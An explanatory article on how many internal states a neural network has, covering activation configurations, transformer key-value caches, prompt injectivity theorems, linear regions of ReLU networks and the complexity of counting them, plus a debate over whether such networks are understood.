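# How Many Internal States a Neural Network Has, and How the Number Grows with Model Size

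## What an internal state of a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar calculations, with settings that a computer tunes until the function fits a body of examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As a network processes an input, it produces a large set of intermediate numbers, and an internal state is, roughly, a condition those numbers can be in. Counts of a network's internal states range from a handful to numbers hundreds of digits long, because researchers use the term for different things.

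### The parts of a network

A neural network is made of connected neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the total. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the network as a graph, with neurons as the nodes and a weight on every connection. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and in the simplest design each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. An *activation* is the number a neuron holds while the network processes a given input. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training sets them, usually by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with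 each new input.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most important activation function for counting states. It turns a total z into max(0, z), so a total of 3 stays 3 and a total of −2 becomes 0. A ReLU neuron can therefore be treated as "off" when its output is exactly zero and "on" when its output is any positive number.

In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once, front to back. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector (a list of numbers) from each step to the next. The update has the form h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h_t is the vector at step t and x_t is the current item. Researchers call h the hidden state. The word "state" fits this design best, because h has to contain everything the network retains from earlier items. A 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden state of a small recurrent network as it read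 sentences word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, includes Elman's study in its history of the field.

Present-day language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step as

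h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. A transformer also holds numbers for all the earlier tokens it can attend to, so the amount it holds at any moment grows with the text.

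The width of a transformer is the number of entries in the residual stream for one token. Elhage and colleagues put it at hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Width is a poor guide to the number of parameters. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) both have a width of 2,880, but one has 20.9 billion parameters and the other has 116.8 billion. The larger model has 36 layers against 24, and 128 alternative MLP blocks per layer against 32. In both models, a small selector picks four of a layer's blocks for each token. A claim that the number of states grows with model size therefore needs to specify the measure of size, such as width or parameter count.

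### Variables, and combinations of their values

The most literal internal state to count is the *configuration*, one complete assignment of values to all the activations the network holds at a moment. Changing one activation in its last decimal place produces a new configuration. The *activation pattern* is coarser because it records only which neurons are on. For ReLU networks, it leads to the study of linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which the network computes one fixed linear formula. In many newer language models, the distinction between "on" and "off" is somewhat arbitrary. Llama 3 and the gpt-oss models use the SwiGLU function, which has no range of inputs where the neuron's output stays at exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff for "off".

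Another way to count states is by behaviour. Two sets of internal values are then the same state if the network would respond identically to any later input, however much the values differ. Computer scientists use much the same method to count the states of an automaton, an idealised machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model responds to it. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space, and the activations as a weighted sum of such directions. Directions can overlap, so a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

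A feature, like a neuron or a dimension, is a variable that can be present or absent, strong or weak. A state is one combination of values across all the variables. One on-off variable allows two states, two allow four, and n allow up to 2^n, so fifteen on-off neurons allow up to 32,768. A figure "in the tens of thousands" could therefore be the width of a very large language model, the number of features in a catalogue, or the number of possible states of fifteen on-off neurons, which are hardly comparable. The number of states can be lower than 2^n because variables constrain each other, which rules out some combinations. For example, a passage wholly in French cannot also be wholly in Japanese.

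Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The rotation would still change a tally of which coordinates are positive. The neurons inside an MLP block are safer units for such a tally, because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

Dynamical systems are mathematical models of how something changes over time. Stein and Raidl point out that what counts as a relevant state of such a system depends on what the researcher wants to explain. They study training, so their states are settings of the weights. When researchers ask about the internal states of a trained network, they hold the weights fixed and let the input vary.

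### Three neurons, worked through

Suppose a network reads two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and has three on-off neurons. Neuron A is on when x is above 0.5, neuron B when y is above 0.5, and neuron C when x + y is above 1.5. The output is "yes" if at least two neurons are on, and "no" otherwise. Three on-off neurons allow 2³ = 8 configurations.

| A | B | C | An input that produces it | Output |
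| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | x = 0.2, y = 0.2 | no |
| on | off | off | x = 0.9, y = 0.2 | no |
| off | on | off | x = 0.2, y = 0.9 | no |
| on | on | off | x = 0.6, y = 0.6 | yes |
| on | on | on | x = 0.9, y = 0.9 | yes |
| off | off | on | none | – |
| on | off | on | none | – |
| off | on | on | none | – |

Neither number can exceed 1, so a total above 1.5 requires both to be above 0.5. Neuron C is therefore on only when A and B are both on, which rules out three of the eight rows. Some input reaches each of the other five configurations. Three of them give "no" and two give "yes", so somebody who cares only about behaviour would count two states.

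Neuron C is redundant, because deleting it and keeping the rule that at least two neurons must be on gives every input the same answer as before. The deletion reduces the possible configurations from eight to four and the reached ones from five to four, while the behavioural count stays at two. Real models also have redundancy, and a count of their configurations includes all of it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and cases where researchers switched off one part and other parts took over its function.

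Researchers could also produce the combinations in the three empty rows by overwriting activations while the model runs. For example, they could turn C on while A and B are off. Anyone counting the network's states has to decide whether to include combinations that no input produces.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

Published statements about the number of states come in three kinds, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

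Examples are enough to prove a lower bound on the number of states. The small network has a different configuration for each of the first, second and last inputs in the table, so it has more than two. Similarly, a language model has more than two behavioural states if it gives three different sets of probabilities for the next word after three different prompts, and such prompts are easy to find. But examples cannot show that there are no more states. Even though the small network has only three neurons, ten inputs drawn uniformly at random from the range of x and y will miss at least one of its five configurations about 58 per cent of the time.

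An upper bound on the number of internal states can be calculated from a network's design, without running the network. Three on-off neurons have at most eight configurations, whatever their weights are. In a gpt-oss model, one token's residual stream has 2,880 entries, and their signs alone allow 2^2880 combinations, a number with 867 digits. The bound gives almost no information about how many of these combinations ever occur.

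Most of the figures between these extremes are estimates that depend on a choice the researcher makes. Suppose the three neurons could each take any value from 0 to 1. If values in the same step of 0.1 count as equal, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 distinct configurations, and if the steps are 0.01, there are a million. The network is the same in both cases, but the *tolerance*, the size of difference below which two things count as one, has changed. Other estimates depend on a setting of the measuring tool, or on how many inputs the researcher tried. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he leads, found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believe that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Both figures count variables, but the smaller is what one method found and the larger is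 a guess about what it missed.

### What is unknown, and whether anyone should call it a mystery

Anyone who has a model's weights can read every activation in it. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are not an explanation. Counting the states is hard partly because each run gives the activations for only one text, and there are too many possible texts to run them all. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, which makes about 40 billion possible texts of two tokens and about eight quadrillion of three, and the models accept texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Even with a complete list of configurations of activations, someone would still have to decide which ones to treat as the same.

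Multiplication gives the maximum number of states a network could have. For a large language model, researchers do not know how many of those states at least one input produces, how many of the states produced affect behaviour, or how many features the model has.

People disagree about whether gaps like these mean that we do not *understand* neural networks. Barez and colleagues say they do, because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and contrasts it with ordinary software, where a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that networks "aren't built; they're grown". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are hard to understand because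 they spread information over many neurons, which makes it difficult to tell which part is responsible for a behaviour, and the methods for finding out rest on major simplifying assumptions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier AI company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing.

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to claims that people cannot understand neural networks. They see these claims as extending mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to a machine whose mechanism is known. They argue that because people designed and built these networks, people know their structure, their purpose, and which function from inputs to target outputs they are meant to approximate. Surprising behaviour is weak evidence against this, they argue, since pendulums and databases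 can also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet experts understand how they work. In their view, "understanding" has no technical meaning in such claims, and the word helps to sell AI by mystifying it. CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, had earlier published a similar reply to Matt Welsh, who had written there that nobody understands how large AI models work, and this reply raised the question of what understanding one would mean.

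The charge of salesmanship has some force against Amodei, whose essay says that Anthropic will try to turn this research to commercial advantage. It is weaker against Barez and colleagues, many of whom work at universities, and it doesn't settle the argument in either case. Guest and colleagues list a network's purpose and construction as known. The other side means something between the two, the procedure that a particular set of trained weights carries out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the idea that calling a model matrix multiplication or next-token prediction could settle a question about its causal mechanisms. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the philosopher Florian Boge separates the opacity of *how* a network learns from the opacity of *what* it learns. The number of internal states is a question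 about what a network learns.

The two camps disagree less about counting than they seem to. Someone who knows the thresholds of the three-neuron network can derive its five reachable configurations and two behaviours by hand. A large language model's weights also contain all the information needed to count its states, but there is no feasible way to carry out the derivation. Guest and colleagues are right that nothing in the mechanism is hidden, and an unknown count is not evidence of anything uncanny inside the model.

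## Every configuration a network could hold

The largest count of a network's states comes from multiplying together the number of values each activation could take. Suppose a vector has m coordinates, each between −R and R, and two values of a coordinate count as different only if they are at least d apart. One coordinate then has at most 1 + 2R/d distinguishable values. Between −1 and 1 at a spacing of 0.5, for example, there are five: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The vector as a whole has at most

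(1 + 2R/d)^m

configurations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the bound depends on having a spacing at all. If coordinates could be any real numbers, even one of them would allow infinitely many configurations. A finer spacing raises the bound, as it did for the three neurons: for 4,096 coordinates between −10 and 10, it is about 10^9,434 at a spacing of 0.1 and about 10^13,522 at 0.01.

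A computer's number format fixes the spacing between values. A number stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values, so m such numbers have at most 2^(mb) configurations. Language models commonly use 16 bits per number. A vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and 2^65,536 is about 10^19,728. In the usual 16-bit format, 256 of the 65,536 bit patterns represent infinities or invalid results, but excluding them only lowers the total to about 10^19,721.

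A model with more parameters can have fewer possible configurations in each residual-stream vector. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model Alibaba released in 2025, with 30.5 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. At 16 bits per number, one vector has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, or about 10^9,864 configurations. Qwen3-8B has about a quarter of the parameters but twice the width. Doubling the width squares the count, so one of its vectors has about 10^19,728 configurations.

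### What a transformer carries from one token to the next

One vector is only a small part of what a transformer holds. At each layer, the attention part computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A later token never changes the key or value of an earlier one, so the software computes them once and keeps them. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

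2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. The size is proportional to the length of the text because every token adds its own entries and, in the standard design, none ever leave.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4 key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers each. It keeps 2 × 48 × 4 × 128 = 49,152 numbers for each token, 24 times as many as in the residual stream vector. At two bytes each, they take up 98,304 bytes, as *Memory Inception* (2026) also reports. That is 786,432 bits, enough for about 10^236,740 configurations from a single token, and each further token multiplies the total by the same factor. The weights also store information, but they add no states because they are the same for every text.

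Cache size, like width, is a poor guide to model size. By Singh's figures, Llama-2-13B stores 0.82 megabytes per token, while the much larger Llama-3-70B stores only 0.33 because its attention heads share keys and values in groups. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, measured three models of about 7 billion parameters and found that they store 512, 128 and 56 kibibytes per token. Mistral 7B, the model that stores 128, attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so its cache stops growing at 512 mebibytes.

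A recurrent network's hidden state, by contrast, never grows, so it has the same number of possible configurations after ten tokens as after ten million. Sufficiently long texts outnumber these configurations, so some different texts must leave the network in the same one. Some recent models combine recurrent layers with layers whose cache grows. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B are recurrent, and the other 16 add 65,536 bytes of cache per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) reports that Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B has 20 recurrent layers and 7 with a growing cache.

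Much of the precision in a cache makes little difference to the output. Singh reports that one compression method cuts each stored number from 16 bits to 3 while hardly worsening the model's text predictions. At 3 bits per number, one token's cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 10^44,389 configurations instead of 10^236,740.

### How many configurations a text can produce

With the weights and the arithmetic fixed, the text determines everything in the cache, so a model cannot reach more caches than there are texts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of n tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, V is 151,936, so it takes about 17.2 bits to specify one token, and the model uses 786,432 bits of cache for each token.

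| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Bits | Possibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One residual stream vector | 32,768 | about 10^9,864 |
| Cache for one token | 786,432 | about 10^236,740 |
| Cache for 1,000 tokens | 786 million | 10 to the power of about 237 million |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens | about 17,213 | about 10^5,182 |

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat all the text a language model can currently see as its state. Each added token leads to a new text, so the model is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of states is the sum of V^i for every length i up to the maximum, and the longest texts account for nearly all of it when V is large. The researchers trained a tiny model with two tokens and a maximum length of three, which has 2 + 4 +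 8 = 14 states, so they could run the model on every one. For GPT-3, they put the number of possible moves between states at about 10^9,632, while its training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

Most of those texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid ones as V × b^(n−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. If b were 10, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 10^1,004 valid texts of 1,000 tokens. But the model can also process gibberish, so the total number of possible texts is still the upper limit.

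A network can use some configurations that no text produces. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of several language models fixed and adjusted one input vector, which could take values that no token has, until the model reproduced a chosen passage from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with over 99 per cent of the tokens correct. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. A count of reachable states excludes such vectors.

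### Whether two texts ever share a state

V^n is an upper bound, and the true number would be lower if different texts led to the same configuration. This hardly ever happens for the full cache. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so two texts that differ at some position have different entries there, unless the two tokens have identical vectors. The question is harder for the last token's vector after the final layer, which is all the model uses to predict the next token. Many steps in computing that vector can discard information, such as normalisation, which rescales each vector, and attention, which blends many vectors into one.

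Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers are injective, meaning that no two prompts lead to the same final vector, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the error) with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. ReLU is not real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, but all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, use activation functions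 that are.

The theorem's proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a line drawn on paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere if at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ before the last token, one such setting has an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts get the same final vector. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of weights with volume into a set without any, except from starting points that themselves have no volume. The number of pairs of prompts is finite, so the argument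 extends to all of them at once. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors, and found no collisions. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its vectors was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. This gave about 343 billion pairs for the small model Gemma 3-1B, again without a collision. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors for every position at one layer. It tries tokens one position at a time until the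 vectors match, and on GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

### What rounding does to the result

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers round them. Kuratov and colleagues calculate how many tokens a vector can hold by dividing its bits by the bits needed to pick one token. For the final vector of Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 32,768 bits ÷ 17.2 bits per token, or about 1,903 tokens. There are more texts of 1,904 tokens than 16-bit vectors of that width, so some of those texts must share a vector. Sampling would almost certainly never find such a pair. If the vectors were spread evenly over all the possibilities, the chance that two random texts collide would be about 1 in 10^9,864. The searches for collisions are good evidence that models do not merge ordinary prompts on a large scale, but they could not have detected collisions this rare.

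Some kinds of text bring the vectors much closer together. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a text with a copy whose last token is repeated. They proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the text grows. When they asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a row of ones, the gap was near the limit of machine precision at a length of around 50. The gap can shrink forever without reaching zero, so this does not contradict the theorem, but rounding can close it. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found were similar, mostly Python snippets that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

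von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, varied the rounding directly, using prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and models of the Llama 3 and Qwen families. At the models' normal 16 bits, no two prompts shared a last-token vector, and after rounding every coordinate to 8 bits there were still no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. That is very few among billions of pairs, but 4,096 coordinates at 4 bits still allow about 10^4,932 configurations. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the weights, not the activations.)

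At full precision, nearly every prompt produces its own state, so the number of states a transformer can reach is roughly the number of possible inputs. That number depends on the vocabulary and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the network. Qwen3-0.6B has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B but the same vocabulary, so for texts of 1,000 tokens the upper limit is 10^5,182 states for both.

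A count of the states a network distinguishes in use has to merge states that behave similarly, even if their behavior is not identical. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to the probabilities a model gives for the next token. Under that extension, these probabilities would also differ for almost any two prompts. In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and ended each with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, but no two final vectors were the same.

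## Patterns of active neurons and linear regions

In a ReLU network, the design itself suggests which configurations to group together. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so all its layers collapse into one formula, such as 3x − 2y + 1. Inputs with the same activation pattern therefore go through the same formula, and the network as a whole is a patchwork of linear pieces. (Strictly speaking, the formulas are affine, because they can include a constant, but researchers usually call them linear.)

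### How neurons cut up the input space

Suppose a network reads two numbers, x and y. The total of a first-layer neuron is zero along a straight line in the plane, and the neuron is on at every point on one side of the line and off on the other. One line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both is divided by them into three pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, which brings the total to seven. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, so one pattern never occurs. The three neurons in the earlier table produced only five patterns because x and y were limited to values between 0 and 1. Over the whole plane, they would produce seven.

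For one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, the number of regions is

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. With 60 neurons and two inputs, that is 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2^m, and every conceivable pattern occurs. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace the formula to a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. It assumes that the lines do not coincide in special ways, for example by being parallel or by meeting three at a point. Random weights almost never produce such coincidences. Convolutional networks usually do, because they apply the same small filter all over an image, and the exact formula that Xiong and colleagues derived for one convolutional layer gives a much smaller number.

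In later layers the boundaries bend, because the formula for a neuron's inputs changes wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons divide the input space into seven regions. The second-layer neuron's boundary bends into a ring that splits six of those regions in two, for a total of 13.

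Depth can greatly raise the maximum, because a layer can fold the input space so that the next layer cuts several parts of it at once. For example, a layer of two neurons can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5). As x goes from 0 to 1, the result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Passing this result through a second layer of the same kind gives four pieces, and a third gives eight. Ten such layers have 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can make at most 21.

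With two inputs, 60 neurons in one layer make at most 1,831 regions. If the same 60 neurons are arranged in six layers of ten, the maximum is between about 547 million and 31 billion, according to bounds that Xiong and colleagues quote from Montúfar's work. According to *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025), the number of regions grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. These figures assume the best possible weights, which training may not come close to finding.

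### One network with three, four, five or seven regions

Even for a tiny network, the count depends on the definition of a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons each. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 have the totals x, y and −y. Neuron 4's total is the output of neuron 2 minus the outputs of neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 5 copies neuron 2, and neuron 6 copies neuron 3. The network's output is neuron 4 minus neuron 5 plus neuron 6.

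Six neurons could form 2^6 = 64 patterns, but only seven occur. Neurons 2 and 3 are never on together, since y and −y cannot both be positive. Neuron 5 always matches neuron 2, neuron 6 always matches neuron 3, and neuron 4 can be on only when neuron 2 is. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
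| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, none of them equivalent to another.

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation region | All inputs with the same pattern | 7 |
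| Proper activation region | The same, but leaving out sets with no area | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex pieces with one formula each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A connected area with one formula, where touching at an edge point is not enough to connect | 3 |
| Closed connected region | The same, but touching is enough | 3 |
| Affine region | All areas with the same formula, connected or not | 3 |

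The count drops from seven to five because the two patterns with y = 0 occur only on half-lines. The output follows one of three formulas, 0, −y or −x. The area where it is −y is not convex and takes two convex pieces to cover, so there are four pieces in total. The last three definitions agree here, but for another function in the paper they give nine, eight and seven. Stargalla and colleagues list the definitions that 22 papers use, and trace several small errors in published work to confusion between them. For example, one algorithm counts open connected regions, although its author meant it to count closed ones.

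The choice between counting patterns and counting formulas usually matters less in larger networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for typical weights most activation regions have different formulas, so the two totals are similar. However, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many regions had formulas similar to those of their neighbours. Merging such regions would lower the count by an amount that depends on how similar two formulas must be to be merged.

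### How many regions real networks have

Hanin and Rolnick also asked how many regions a network has on average, as opposed to at most. For a network with N neurons and n inputs, where N is at least n, they proved that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, within a large enough cube of input space, is at most

(T × N)^n / n!

where T is a constant. The theorem has four conditions. The weights must come from a continuous distribution, and so must the biases, even once all the weights are known. The neurons' totals must not, on average, change too steeply as the input changes. And the biases must not cluster too tightly around any value. T depends on the steepness and the clustering, and the number of layers does not appear in the formula.

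The simplest case is a network with a single input, where a neuron adds a region each time its total crosses zero. To cross many times, the total has to swing widely and repeatedly, or make small swings around exactly the right level. Random weights rarely produce either pattern, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are hard to learn by gradient descent. They had no proof that the steepness and clustering stay limited during training, so they tested this.

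They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes in input space that passed through the origin and two training images. The count began at about half the square of the number of neurons, dipped slightly, and recovered, changing little overall in 20 passes through the data. One of the networks had three layers of 20 neurons, for which half the square of 60 is 1,800. That is close to the 1,831 regions of a single layer of 60 neurons, so depth had added almost no regions.

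The 1,800 regions are a tiny fraction of the 2^60, or about 10^18, conceivable patterns of 60 neurons, but they are only the regions on one slice of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the full space has 784 dimensions. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit is 2^N per unit of volume, which doesn't rule out any of the conceivable patterns. The 20 neurons of the first layer alone would produce all 2^20, or about a million, of their patterns somewhere in the full space, unless their weight vectors happened to be linearly dependent. Most of the inputs that produce these patterns look nothing like a digit. Running the network on all 60,000 training images could reveal at most 60,000 patterns, however many exist.

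Another of their experiments avoids this problem, because the plane was the network's whole input space. They trained a network of 96 neurons, in three layers of 32, to memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for random points. More regions would have helped with this task. The number of regions started near the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 and rose as the network memorised more points, but never by more than a small factor. Training failed when the network had the most points to memorise.

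Later work also points to a gap between the number of linear regions a network could have and the number it has. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on the number of linear pieces along a straight line through input space. The limit is found by adding one to each layer's width and multiplying the results. For three layers of 32 neurons, it is 33³ = 35,937. Hanin and Rolnick had counted about 96 pieces along such lines in an MNIST network of that shape, or one for each neuron. Qi and colleagues also counted every region within a bounded area for small networks trained on random labels. The number of regions could fall sharply as they added more points to learn, and in the hardest cases the networks often failed to separate the two labels. This agrees with the failed runs in the earlier experiments. A low count may therefore mean that training went badly,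 rather than that the task was simple.

The arrangement of the regions is more predictable than their number. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth, which gives a limit of 1,568 for MNIST. In their experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

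### Why no fast method works for every network

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how the time to solve it grows with its size. They call an algorithm fast if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing true or false for each variable. A computer can easily check a given choice, even though finding one that works may take very long. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and most experts believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems.

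For a network with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions. The simple formula for one layer only works when the boundaries where neurons switch on or off don't line up in special ways. Suppose a network has inputs a, b and c, and three neurons that are on when a > b, b > c and c > a respectively. The formula gives eight regions, but the three neurons can't all be on, and they can all be off only if the inputs are equal. That leaves six regions with any volume, one for each order of the inputs. With many inputs and an arbitrary list of such comparisons, counting the consistent outcomes is #P-hard. Deciding whether a one-layer network has more than one region is easy, because it only requires checking whether the bends caused by different neurons cancel out.

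With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the network's formulas. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network's output is zero everywhere except in a small bump around each combination of 0s and 1s that makes the logical formula true. If no combination does, the output has no bumps and the network has a single region. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a network has one region or several could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP. The same construction makes it hard to decide whether two networks compute the same function, and comparing a network with an automaton can be hard too.

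Approximation is no easier under these four definitions. Stargalla and colleagues built networks with three hidden layers and n inputs that have one region if the logical formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 regions if it has a solution. With 20 inputs, the network has either one region or more than a million, so even a very rough estimate would show whether the formula has a solution. They proved a slightly weaker result for two hidden layers. For convex regions, they do not know whether any algorithm is certain to finish.

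These theorems show that no fast method works on every network, including networks built to be difficult. They don't establish how hard it is to count the regions of a particular trained network. In the hard cases, the only other regions may be near one of 2^n corners. In an ordinary network, however, it is easy to find three inputs with three different local formulas, which proves that there are more than two regions. Stargalla and colleagues list faster algorithms for trained networks as an open problem. They also warn that regions can be hard to count even when a network has few of them. Their results on approximation do not cover activation patterns, which most practical methods estimate.

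### Estimating the count for a particular network

One way to estimate the number of patterns is to count how many times it can be halved before none are left. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, wrote the network as a set of linear constraints with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, so that each pattern that occurs is one solution. Their method picks a few neurons at random and keeps only the patterns in which an odd number of them are on, which removes about half the patterns. It repeats this until no pattern is left, then starts again with new random choices. If some patterns usually survive ten halvings, the network probably has around 2^10, or a thousand, patterns. Repeating the whole procedure gives a lower bound that holds with a stated probability, which Serra and Ramalingam set at 95 per cent.

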